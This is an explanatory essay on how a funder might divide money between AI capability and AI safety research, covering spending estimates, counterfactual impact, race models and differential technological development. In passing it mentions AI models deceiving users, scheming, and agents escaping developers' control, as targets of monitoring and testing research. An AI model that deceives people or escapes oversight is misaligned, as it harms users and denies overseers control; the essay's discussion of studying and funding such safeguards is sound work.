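# Splitting research funds between AI capability and AI safety when advances cannot be recalled

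## What the funder is deciding

Governments, charitable foundations and the companies that build AI systems all fund AI research. Each decides, openly or by default, how much to spend on making the systems more capable and how much on making them safer. As in any budget, money spent on one project is unavailable for another, but research also produces knowledge that spreads. Unlike a bad tax, which a government can repeal the following year, a method of building dangerous machines cannot be taken back once people have read about it.

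### Four terms

Capability research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or the same for less money or computing power. Examples include designing a model that recognises objects in photographs better than any earlier one, and halving the cost of running it. Safety research is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm at a given level of capability. One example is building software that watches an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself, issuing commands as it goes) and stops it before it breaks into someone else's computer. The software makes the agent less dangerous without making it more capable.

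Diffusion is the spread of a research result from its producers to others who can use it. Some funders require it. Foresight, an institute that funds work on AI, science and safety, requires grantees to open-source everything its money pays for, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds what in the field. Foresight's grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000.

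A step is irreversible when no later decision can undo it without unacceptable expense or harm. The usual example is releasing an open-weight model, where the developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. If the developer changes its mind a month later, it can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's machines.

Grant applications are harder to sort into capability and safety research than these definitions suggest, partly because one technique can serve both purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, follows this technique as a safety direction and finds that it "dissolved into mainstream ML" (machine learning). That is not surprising,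 because a model that does what people ask is less likely to misbehave and is also a much better product.

Knowledge about capabilities blurs the line too. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security, and the area that came out on top was the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow. A safety body would use such work to see a dangerous ability coming, but a developer could use it to decide what to train next. (Only three people rated the importance of that area and four its tractability, so its first place is shaky.)

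Sorting projects is also difficult in practice because whoever does it usually sees what the researchers intended, not what they achieved. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group, had this problem when it sorted grants from the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for *Trust Issues*. Its analysts drew 500 abstracts at random from fiscal years 2018 to 2022, discarded those unrelated to AI, and classified the rest by hand. Between 10% and 15% of AI grant money each year went to projects whose main aim was "trustworthy" AI. When projects with such an aim in second or third place were included, the share over the five years was roughly 18%. Some projects advance both sides, such as a new method that scores better on a benchmark and is also easier to interpret. A later section discusses how to treat these projects, but how they are labelled clearly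 changes the totals.

### Who holds the money

A government research agency controls topics and conditions by writing the calls for proposals and deciding what reviewers should reward. The NSF was putting nearly $800 million a year into AI research, by FAS's account. Most agency grantees work in universities and expect to publish, so an agency that pays for a result usually pays to spread it too. Agencies also routinely fund both capability and safety research. FAS counted university computing clusters as capability spending because they are useful for AI research in general.

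A philanthropic foundation controls less, but it can choose more freely. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest charitable funder of AI safety. It finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications, and Manifund's digest gives their range as $12,000 to $160 million. Most foundations in the digest are included because they fund safety, and many of them hardly face the choice between safety and capability. Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, does face it. It gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025, while its broader AI portfolio leans towards beneficial uses and accelerating capabilities.

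A laboratory controls chips, which it divides among capability research, safety research and serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of this choice, assumes that a company at the frontier (the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time) starts by giving 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Real shares change quickly. By the estimates Gan collects, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put about three quarters of its 2024 computing budget into research and development, and about half of its 2025 budget.

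The best recent accounts come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has filed to go public. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. A laboratory can also keep a result to itself, a power few grant-makers use.

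### What each side spends

Large totals for AI capability spending are usually based on capital spending, the money that technology companies put into data centres and chips. The late 2024 essay *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* gave a figure of $235 billion a year for four big firms, which is now far out of date. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a Financial Times count made after the firms' first-quarter results. It put their planned spending at about $725 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025.

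Only part of this money buys capability research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, including what it used to answer users. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest serves other companies and other purposes.

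Figures for safety funding come mostly from philanthropy, and they are rising fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund puts the foundation's 2025 total at $409 million. The totals differ because Manifund counts everything on the public lists of two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks, and leaves out grants that the foundation did not publish.

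The amounts for all thirteen funders in Manifund's table total about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Some dollars are counted twice, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, which then makes grants of its own. The 2026 column also mixes grants with plans. It includes $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, although by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. The table omits the laboratories' own spending on safety and nearly all public money.

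The laboratories' own spending is the hardest part to see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three measures that companies could publish, including how they allocate computing power. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, for Reuters, reports that safety used about 6% of the company's AI research computing in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computing for research that AI itself carried out. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, for Bloomberg, gives the same range. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates the week to 13–20 July but treats the 12% as AI-driven work's share of all research computing. Reuters and Bloomberg agree, so their reading is safer.

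Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. But the figures are one company's measurements of itself over one week. Proposals for a fixed safety share would set it far higher. One that Gan cites would give at least a third of AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

Even so, if that week were typical and the 6% share held across the whole $5.93 billion, Anthropic would have used about $356 million of computing on safety in six months, roughly what Coefficient Giving committed in all of 2025. Neither condition is certain, and the $5.93 billion includes internal use that may not be research. Salaries would be extra. Still, the comparison is good enough to show that counting only charitable grants misses a big part of safety spending.

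Public programmes are small beside both. FAS estimated that the NSF spent around $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million, on programmes devoted mainly to trustworthy AI. That estimate is several years old, and "trustworthy" there includes privacy and fairness. Robustness, the category nearest to safety in the sense used here, received about 6% of the computing directorate's AI money. Newer schemes include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which Manifund puts at over £27 million. Only part of that is public money, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers. In the United States, the NSF and the defence research agency DARPA run AI Forge, which pays universities to work on interpretability, control and robustness. Its current round offers awards of about $1.5 million over one year.

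### Why "100 to 1" can mean almost anything

People often compress all this into a single ratio of capability spending to safety spending. Simple division of the figures above gives the following.

| Capability side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four firms' capital spending, late 2024: $235 billion | The 2024 essay's estimate of safety spending: $0.1–0.2 billion | about 1,200–2,400 to 1 |
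| Four firms' capital spending, 2025: $410 billion | Manifund's funders, 2025: $0.57 billion | about 720 to 1 |
| Four firms' planned capital spending, 2026: $725 billion | Manifund's funders, expected 2026: $1.85 billion | about 390 to 1 |
| Anthropic's other research computing, one week of July 2026: 94% | Safety: 6% | about 16 to 1 |
| Other AI grants of the NSF's computing directorate, 2018–2022: 85–90% | Mainly trustworthy AI: 10–15% | about 6–9 to 1 |

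These rows are accurate, but none of them compares the world's capability research with its safety research. The first three divide the cost of buildings and chips, which last for years and are mostly used for work other than capability research, by one year of charitable grants. The Anthropic row compares similar quantities but leaves out customers, salaries and every other company. In the NSF row, the "other" grants include many that only apply existing AI to fields such as climatology.

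Definitions in the middle of the range easily give a ratio of capability to safety spending near 100 to 1. If the frontier laboratories use half of the 2026 capital spending, which is generous on Epoch AI's estimate, and two thirds of their part goes to research, as at Anthropic, they spend about $240 billion on research, or 130 times Manifund's $1.85 billion for safety. Counting the laboratories' own safety work as well, and assuming that all of them match Anthropic's 6%, adds about $14 billion to safety and lowers the ratio to about 14 to 1. These are rough estimates, and there is no particular reason to think that the other laboratories do match Anthropic, but this single change of definition cut the ratio nearly tenfold. A funder who hears such a ratio should ask whose spending it includes, over what period, and on which side the speaker put work that serves both.

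### Seven questions and an example

A ratio, even a good one, describes what everyone else is doing. It does not tell a funder what to do with the next dollar. That decision breaks down into seven questions, and the sections that follow take them in this order:

1. What does the money change, when others are funding the same research?
2. Which side does each project advance, and by how much?
3. Can anyone recall the result once it is out?
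4. Should the funder pay for capability work now, or wait until it knows more?
5. How much safety spending do models of economic growth and catastrophe support?
6. Where does the extra safety money come from, especially in a laboratory, where it must come out of either customers' service or capability research?
7. How should the funder choose a split when nobody can agree on the probabilities?

Asking the questions in this order saves some work. If a grant would change nothing, the funder does not need to decide whether its result can be recalled. A funder that should wait on capability projects has also answered part of the question of how to split its money.

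The example here is an imaginary public fund with $100 million for one year. It owns no laboratory and pays outside research groups, which publish what they find. Its board is considering three capability/safety splits: 80/20, 50/50 and 20/80. The last step compares them.

The same sum is a much larger share of safety funding than of capability spending. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use was $5.93 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $33 million a day. The $80 million that an 80/20 split gives to capability research equals about two and a half days of that spending. Under a 20/80 split, the $80 million for safety would equal about 14% of what Manifund's funders gave in 2025, though only about 4% of what they expect to give in 2026. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts what an extra $10 million over two years could achieve in a single research area. At $10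 million per area, the three splits would pay for work in two, five or eight safety areas.

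## Estimating what the money changes when others fund the same research

Suppose the imaginary fund gives a university group $10 million to make AI models cheaper to run, and the group succeeds. The fund cannot take credit for the whole result, because a chip maker might have paid for the same work, or a laboratory might have found the same method three months later. The counterfactual effect of the grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. To estimate this, the fund must work out what others would have paid for anyway, how they react to the grant, and how much the resulting increase in funding adds to a field of that size.

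### Net new money

Let G be the grant, d the fraction of it that replaces money others would have spent on the same work, and a the money that each granted dollar attracts. The net new money is then G × (1 − d + a). Suppose a funder grants $10 million to a university project that had a 60% chance of being paid for by someone else, and the university adds $1 million of its own as a condition of the grant. The expected net new money is $10 million × (1 − 0.6 + 0.1), or $5 million. Economists call replacing other funders' money crowding out and attracting more money crowding in.

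These figures are invented, but a funder can estimate d by following up on applications it narrowly rejected. If most of those projects found money elsewhere within a year, the successful applicants would probably have found it too. This works better for university projects, which leave public traces, than for research inside companies.

The effect of a grant also depends on where the displaced money goes. If the fund pays for a safety project that Coefficient Giving would have backed, Coefficient Giving can spend the money on the next project on its list, which is probably also about safety. The fund has then in effect paid for that next project. A laboratory is different because it can use the same chips for safety and capability research. If an outsider pays for safety tests that the laboratory would have run anyway, the laboratory can use the chips it saves to train a bigger model, in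 which case the grant has in effect funded capability research. The funder can require the laboratory to maintain its own safety spending, but checking this takes figures that few laboratories publish.

A grant for capability research often affects when a result arrives more than whether it arrives. When several rich companies are looking for the same method, one of them will probably find it, so a grantee who finds it first has brought it forward by some months. The grant's effect, good or bad, comes from having the method that much sooner.

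### Returns that fall as a field grows

A dollar usually does less in a crowded field, where others have already funded the best projects. A common way to express this is to assume logarithmic returns, so that a field with yearly spending S produces results worth V = k ln S, where k is a constant that reflects how much the field matters. Every doubling of S then adds the same value, about 0.69k, whether spending rises from $1 billion to $2 billion or from $100 billion to $200 billion. The value of one more dollar is the slope of this curve, k/S.

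The earlier rough estimates for 2026 were about $240 billion for the frontier laboratories' research and $1.85 billion for giving by Manifund's safety funders. If k is the same for both fields, a safety dollar is worth about 130 times as much as a capability dollar. Including the laboratories' own safety work, estimated as before, reduces the ratio to about 14. Manifund's funders expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, so by this formula a charitable safety dollar now buys less than a third of what it bought a year earlier.

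The value of k need not be the same for both fields, and the board's disagreements are likely to be about how the two values compare. Someone who thinks a 1% larger capability field is worth 200 times as much as a 1% larger safety field should fund capability research. Someone who thinks faster capability research does net harm gives it a negative k and should not fund it. The formula rarely favors a split, because $100 million is tiny beside the $240 billion spent on capability and small even beside the $1.85 billion spent on safety. All the money should go to safety if the ratio of capability's k to safety's is below about 123, and to capability if it is above about 130. An even split is best only at a ratio of about 126. The case for a split has to rest on something other than the formula, such as doubt about the ratio or neglected areas in both fields.

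Logarithmic returns are an assumption, and other curves give smaller gaps. The 2024 essay *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* compares an eightfold rise in safety spending, to $1.6 billion a year, with a doubling of the time available for research. This comparison fits returns that grow with the square root of the number of researchers. With square-root returns and the same formula for both fields, the safety dollar's advantage falls from 130 times to about 11 times, or from 14 times to about 4 times.

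Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion to the economic model of a laboratory's computing described earlier, also uses square roots. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles its pace, while quadrupling a laboratory's safety share makes safety knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast, because half of the learning happens without dedicated computing. Nobody has measured these curves well enough to choose between them. Under all of them, the effect of new money depends on the size of the field, so a funder should at least know that size before contributing.

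### Capability grants that still change something

The $240 billion covers the capability field unevenly. Companies fund research they expect to profit from, which leaves gaps where a public or charitable grant can have a large counterfactual effect.

One gap is methods unlike those the laboratories already use. If the world spends $20 million a year on some unfashionable way of building AI systems, another $10 million enlarges that field by half, and d is probably close to zero. But there is usually a good reason a method is unfashionable, so k may be close to zero as well.

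Efficiency gains are harder to judge. A method that saved 1% of the laboratories' $240 billion would be worth $2.4 billion a year, or 240 times a $10 million grant, but savings that large also lead the laboratories to look for such methods themselves. A grant changes more when it funds savings they have little reason to seek, such as in running small models on old hardware, or when it pays for publishing a method they have found and kept secret.

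Public computing power helps people whom the market serves badly. A university group that cannot afford a cluster will not run its experiment, so a shared cluster allows research, including some safety research, that would not otherwise happen.

An open-weight model has a similar effect, since it reaches people who could never have trained one. A public release adds little if a company has already published a model almost as good, but the first open model at a new level of ability could change a great deal.

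### What a safety grant can buy

Even in a small field, a grant can add less research than it pays for. O'Brien and colleagues name a shortage of technically skilled researchers as one of the field's main bottlenecks. Suppose $10 million pays for 20 researchers for a year, and 12 of them would have done safety research anyway. The grant has added eight researchers and perhaps raised everyone's salary. This problem gets worse when funders expect to triple their spending in a year, as they seem to in Manifund's table, because training a researcher takes longer than approving a grant. Paying for training avoids the problem, but the benefit comes later.

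Computing power is another limit, since $10 million would cover roughly seven hours of what Anthropic uses for training, research and internal purposes. Many safety questions concern the newest models, which outsiders can study only as far as the developer allows. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments subsidise access to frontier models, possibly through the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers shared computing and tools, or through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

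Their survey is also the best guide to which areas can use money now. Between December 2024 and March 2025, respondents scored research areas from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first was that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores, and these five came first.

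| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
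| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |

Agent monitoring has the firmest support, with nine raters, while the other four areas have three or four each. The sample also introduces a bias, because many respondents were judging the prospects of their own work. The team mainly recruited researchers whose papers it had used as examples of each area, and asked them to rate the areas they knew. It is therefore not surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

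The respondents rated eight other areas as important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Some are in security engineering, such as controlling who can access a model's parameters and protecting the supply chain for hardware and software. Others concern understanding what happens inside a model, including how to elicit knowledge stored in it. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need larger programmes that last several years, which a fund with a one-year budget could not promise to support.

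### Why companies underfund safety

Safety research would need less outside money if companies had enough reason to pay for it. In a legal analysis of AI insurance, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that they do not, partly because the costs are fixed and come first, while much of the benefit goes to others. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in insurance as the remedy.)

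Suppose a laboratory could spend $50 million developing a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. The cost doesn't depend on how many customers the laboratory has, and the laboratory must pay it before anyone knows whether the method works. If it does work, rivals can copy it. A laboratory that expects to capture a third of the benefit will pay only if it thinks the method is worth more than $150 million to the industry, so it will turn down many projects whose total benefit exceeds their cost.

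An unsafe system often harms people who are not its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of intimate images made without the subject's consent. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace. Extra testing also delays a release, and a less cautious competitor can win customers in the meantime.

The market already pays for some safety, since people will not buy, for example, a self-driving car that crashes. Trout therefore finds less need for outside correction when a product harms its own buyers than when a catastrophe harms third parties. So a safety grant is likely to change more if it goes to preventing harm to outsiders, such as harm from an escaped AI agent or AI help with a weapon, than if it improves qualities that customers already demand.

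### The argument that a careful developer should lead

The most serious argument for funding capability research is that rivals will build more powerful systems whether or not a given funder helps. On this view, refusing to fund the research only makes it more likely that someone careless or hostile builds them first. A careful developer in the lead could study the strongest models, do safety research with them, and use part of its lead time to take precautions.

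In international politics, the argument often concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that AI systems do not do quite what people intend.

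In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the case for racing to AGI rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would let a country dominate all others, a country's security depends on who gains that advantage, and some other country is racing or likely to race. They also grant that safety research may depend on having advanced models to study, so that slowing capability research would slow safety research too.

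The grant also has to change who leads without speeding everyone up. If it changes neither who leads nor how fast anyone goes, it is wasted. If it mostly speeds up the rivals as well, the lead disappears and everyone reaches the dangerous systems sooner.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the racers' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

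Adding the danger of racing changes this. Suppose, with invented figures, that one racer brings a 30% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, and two racers bring 70%. Racing alone is now worth 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, so a side that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If the rival races anyway, joining in is worth 0.6 and staying out is worth 0, so racing still makes sense. But if losing is less bad, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0, staying out is worth 0.7 and neither side should race. The case for racing depends on how dangerous a second racer is and how bad it is to lose.

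Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, a US research organisation. In their basic model, two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Exactly one will build AGI, but the other still gains something from using it, and both hold the same beliefs about benefits and dangers. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration, both tend to accelerate, even where both would do better by slowing down together. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. So evidence about danger can change the outcome if both countries believe it, and the race argument leaves out the value of research that produces such evidence.

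Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They think it raises the risk of losing control of AI and could provoke a rival into a preventive war, that the winner's advantage may be smaller than advocates of racing expect, and that agreements and deterrence can influence whether a rival races. They accept that racing may be justified against a rival certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible. This is the weakest part of their case, since much of the disagreement about policy is over how certain it is that a rival will race.

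### What a subsidy does to the other developers

Even if racing makes sense, it does not follow that money for a careful developer makes the world safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled what happens when somebody makes computing power cheaper for competing developers. Each developer divides the computing it buys between performance and safety. Its chance of winning a fixed prize is its share of total performance, and a disaster costs everyone. Performance p and safety s, which stands for the odds that the developer causes no disaster, follow two formulas:

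p = B × (computing for performance)^β

s = A × (computing for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and β and α measure how fast the results grow with computing. The important parameter is the exponent θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

If cheaper computing lets a developer double both its safety and capability work, the odds of avoiding a disaster, s, change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds improve by 19% if θ is 0.5 and worsen by 16% if θ is 1.5. A subsidy for everyone therefore makes the race safer when θ is below α/β and more dangerous when θ is above that ratio. The effects of subsidizing a single developer are less obvious.

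| Who gets the subsidy | When it helps | When it backfires or does worse than helping the rival |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, on a huge scale | The rival can no longer compete, so the developer can afford high safety | The developer values performance for its own sake and keeps pushing |
| The more productive developer | θ is fairly high | θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster; at very high θ, no subsidy is best |
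| The developer who thinks safety is hard | The rival thinks safety trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster | Their views differ only a little, or every developer can cause a disaster |
| The developer who would lose more in a disaster | Only under particular combinations of the other values | In many of the cases tested |

The last row directly contradicts the race argument. Helping the careful developer puts pressure on the careless one, which cuts corners on safety to keep up, and the careful one may be unable to make up for this. Helping the careless developer can ease that pressure. These conclusions come from solving the game numerically at many chosen points, not from a proof. The game also assumes that developers choose only once and cannot leave the race.

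*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some support from human behaviour. Participants who were behind in a simple race game were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. People in an experiment are not AI companies, but the same pressure on a laggard makes a moderate subsidy dangerous in the model.

The effect of extra money also depends on the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. More money per firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk changes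 sign at that critical number. Extra money makes the race more dangerous when there are many firms, but with few firms it can improve safety because developers have room to spend on both, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. The model also supports the case for a public AI project that puts safety first, which could make private competitors more cautious.

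These results depend on firms seeing enormous value in being first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also make firms hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Firms are more likely to rush when moving first gives them an advantage and when their systems resemble each other.

### Restraint and safety grants in a race

The race argument is stronger when one laboratory acts alone. In Gan's scenario, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each puts half of its computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one laboratory cuts that share almost to zero, its rivals reduce theirs to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that bound all three to the same low share would reduce it to 6%. One laboratory's restraint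 therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would, so the claim that "rivals will advance anyway" is only partly true.

Gan's numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusts the strength of competition until the laboratories choose the assumed 50%. The result also depends on safety knowledge building up over time. Otherwise, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the race.

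A race also cancels part of what a safety grant achieves. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same pace. But they respond to the lower danger by moving faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tries, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. A funder who accepted this model would expect a safety result to reduce risk by about 70% as much as it would at an unchanged pace.

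Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a reason to value safety research more highly. In their game, two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm passes the threshold. They mainly study equilibria in which firms respond only to the current position. Among these, only racing is possible when the risk is low, only a slower pace is possible when it is high, and both are possible in between. Faster safety progress widens the range in which firms can sustain restraint, because a firm that keeps to the threshold can still grow as quickly as the threshold rises. But it does not remove the temptation to race, and restraint becomes harder the longer firms can hide their progress.

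The results differ because safety progress has a different effect in each model. In Gan's, it makes speed less dangerous, so the laboratories want more speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it means firms lose less by waiting. Both effects could operate at once, and neither model measures their relative size, so the 70% is a reasonable caution rather than a discount to apply automatically.

The race argument hardly applies to the imaginary fund. Its grantees publish their results, so it could keep a careful developer ahead only until rivals copied them. For a longer lead, it would have to give the money to one laboratory and let it keep the findings secret. Even then, $100 million is a few days' spending for a leading laboratory and far too little to make rivals give up. Helping one developer with a subsidy that small can make everyone less safe.

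## Sorting projects by what they advance

A grant can add research of the wrong kind. The usual idea for telling which kind it adds is differential technological development, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because a ban is very hard to enforce fully in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. But people can influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which arrives first. He therefore wanted to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He regarded work that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security,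 unless a responsible country does it and gains a lead over its potential enemies.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) singled out technologies that raise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, according to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of its argument. Muehlhauser and Salamon extended the idea from technology to knowledge in general. Under their version, AI safety work should outpace capability work, so that safe superhuman systems come before arbitrary ones. The research group Convergence Analysis traces these versions in a summary of the concept.

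The fullest academic treatment is by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*. They look for pairs of technologies in which one reduces the risk of the other, and ask whether a government or funder can change which comes first. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples of technologies that reduce risk in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing itself, like the code locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Defensive technologies reduce the harm it does without changing it, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal. In AI, training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons would be a safety technology. Software that repairs security holes before an AI hacker finds them would be defensive, and a program that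 predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot plan or act might substitute for a general system.

According to Sandberg, this approach works better when the protective technology acts directly on the problem and evaluators can tell whether it succeeded. It works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict, and AI is among the most general. A narrow project, such as a monitor for AI agents, is easier to judge than AI as a whole.

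Experts can misjudge what research will advance even when they have a strong motive to get it right. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to make surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, goes further and doubts that the category is clear enough to be useful. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. Some well-informed people told him that brain-computer interfaces were "obviously" defensive, and others said they were obviously offensive. He warns that funders who rely on such labels could create more problems than they solve. His objection applies mostly to the long-run effects of new technologies, since he accepts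 that some work, such as aircraft safety engineering, clearly reduces risk.

### A score instead of a label

A funder can avoid some of these arguments by giving each project two numbers instead of one label. Let s be the safety gain from a project and c its capability gain. The project's net value is then

value = s − λc

where λ (lambda) is the harm the funder assigns to one unit of capability, measured in units of safety. If λ is 0.5, the funder would give up half a unit of safety to prevent one unit of capability.

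Both gains should be counterfactual, so c covers only what the grant adds or brings forward. λ should also be net of benefits such as better medicine and higher incomes. Convergence Analysis points out that reducing risk is not the same as doing good. For example, slowing a technology that is only very slightly dangerous and would greatly improve people's lives may leave the world worse off.

Suppose the imaginary fund has three applications, each for $10 million, which its reviewers have scored. Project A is a cheaper way to train models, with c = 10 and s = 1. Project B is a monitor for AI agents, with c = 1 and s = 6. Project C is a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably, with c = 5 and s = 7.

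| λ | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 5 | 2 | B, C, A |
| 0.5 | −4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | B, C, A |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.95 | 6.75 | C, B, A |
| −1 | 11 | 7 | 12 | C, A, B |
| −2 | 21 | 8 | 17 | A, C, B |

Project C has one more unit of safety than B and four more units of capability, so C is better only if four units of capability do less harm than one unit of safety does good, which requires λ below 0.25. Project A has positive value only when λ is below 0.1. At any higher λ, the fund should reject A even if it has money left over.

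The board can also use the scores to see which disagreements matter. If one member thinks λ is 0.4 and another thinks it is 2, they can both vote for B. If they think it is 0.2 and 0.3, they disagree about B and C, but the wrong choice would score only 0.2 units lower by either member's estimate. If λ is 1, choosing C would score 3 units lower than choosing B.

Some projects advance both capability and safety, so a board that has promised an 80/20 or 20/80 split needs a rule for classifying them. A cautious rule is to count a project as safety research only if its value stays positive at the highest λ that any board member defends. B's value is positive when λ is below 6, and C's when λ is below 1.4. If the highest λ on the board is 2, B counts as safety research and C as capability research.

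Using a single λ is a simplification, because a unit of capability may do little harm in a weak system and a great deal in one that is nearly able to escape its developers' control. The rule also treats s and c as separate, though some safety gains require capability gains, and some make it easier to release a dangerous system.

### When capability is good for safety

At λ = 0, projects are ranked by safety gain alone. A funder who thinks that more capable AI makes the world safer on balance has a negative λ. A overtakes B when λ falls below about −0.56, and overtakes C when λ falls below −1.2.

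Bostrom made one of the best-known cases for a negative λ in the same passage of his 2002 paper that introduced the principle. He listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He accepted that it was dangerous, but thought humanity would have to face that danger at some point anyway, and that getting superintelligence early would help with other dangers. It could advise on policy and speed up the development of defences against self-replicating nanomachines, shortening the time people were exposed to the nanomachines. Developing them first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

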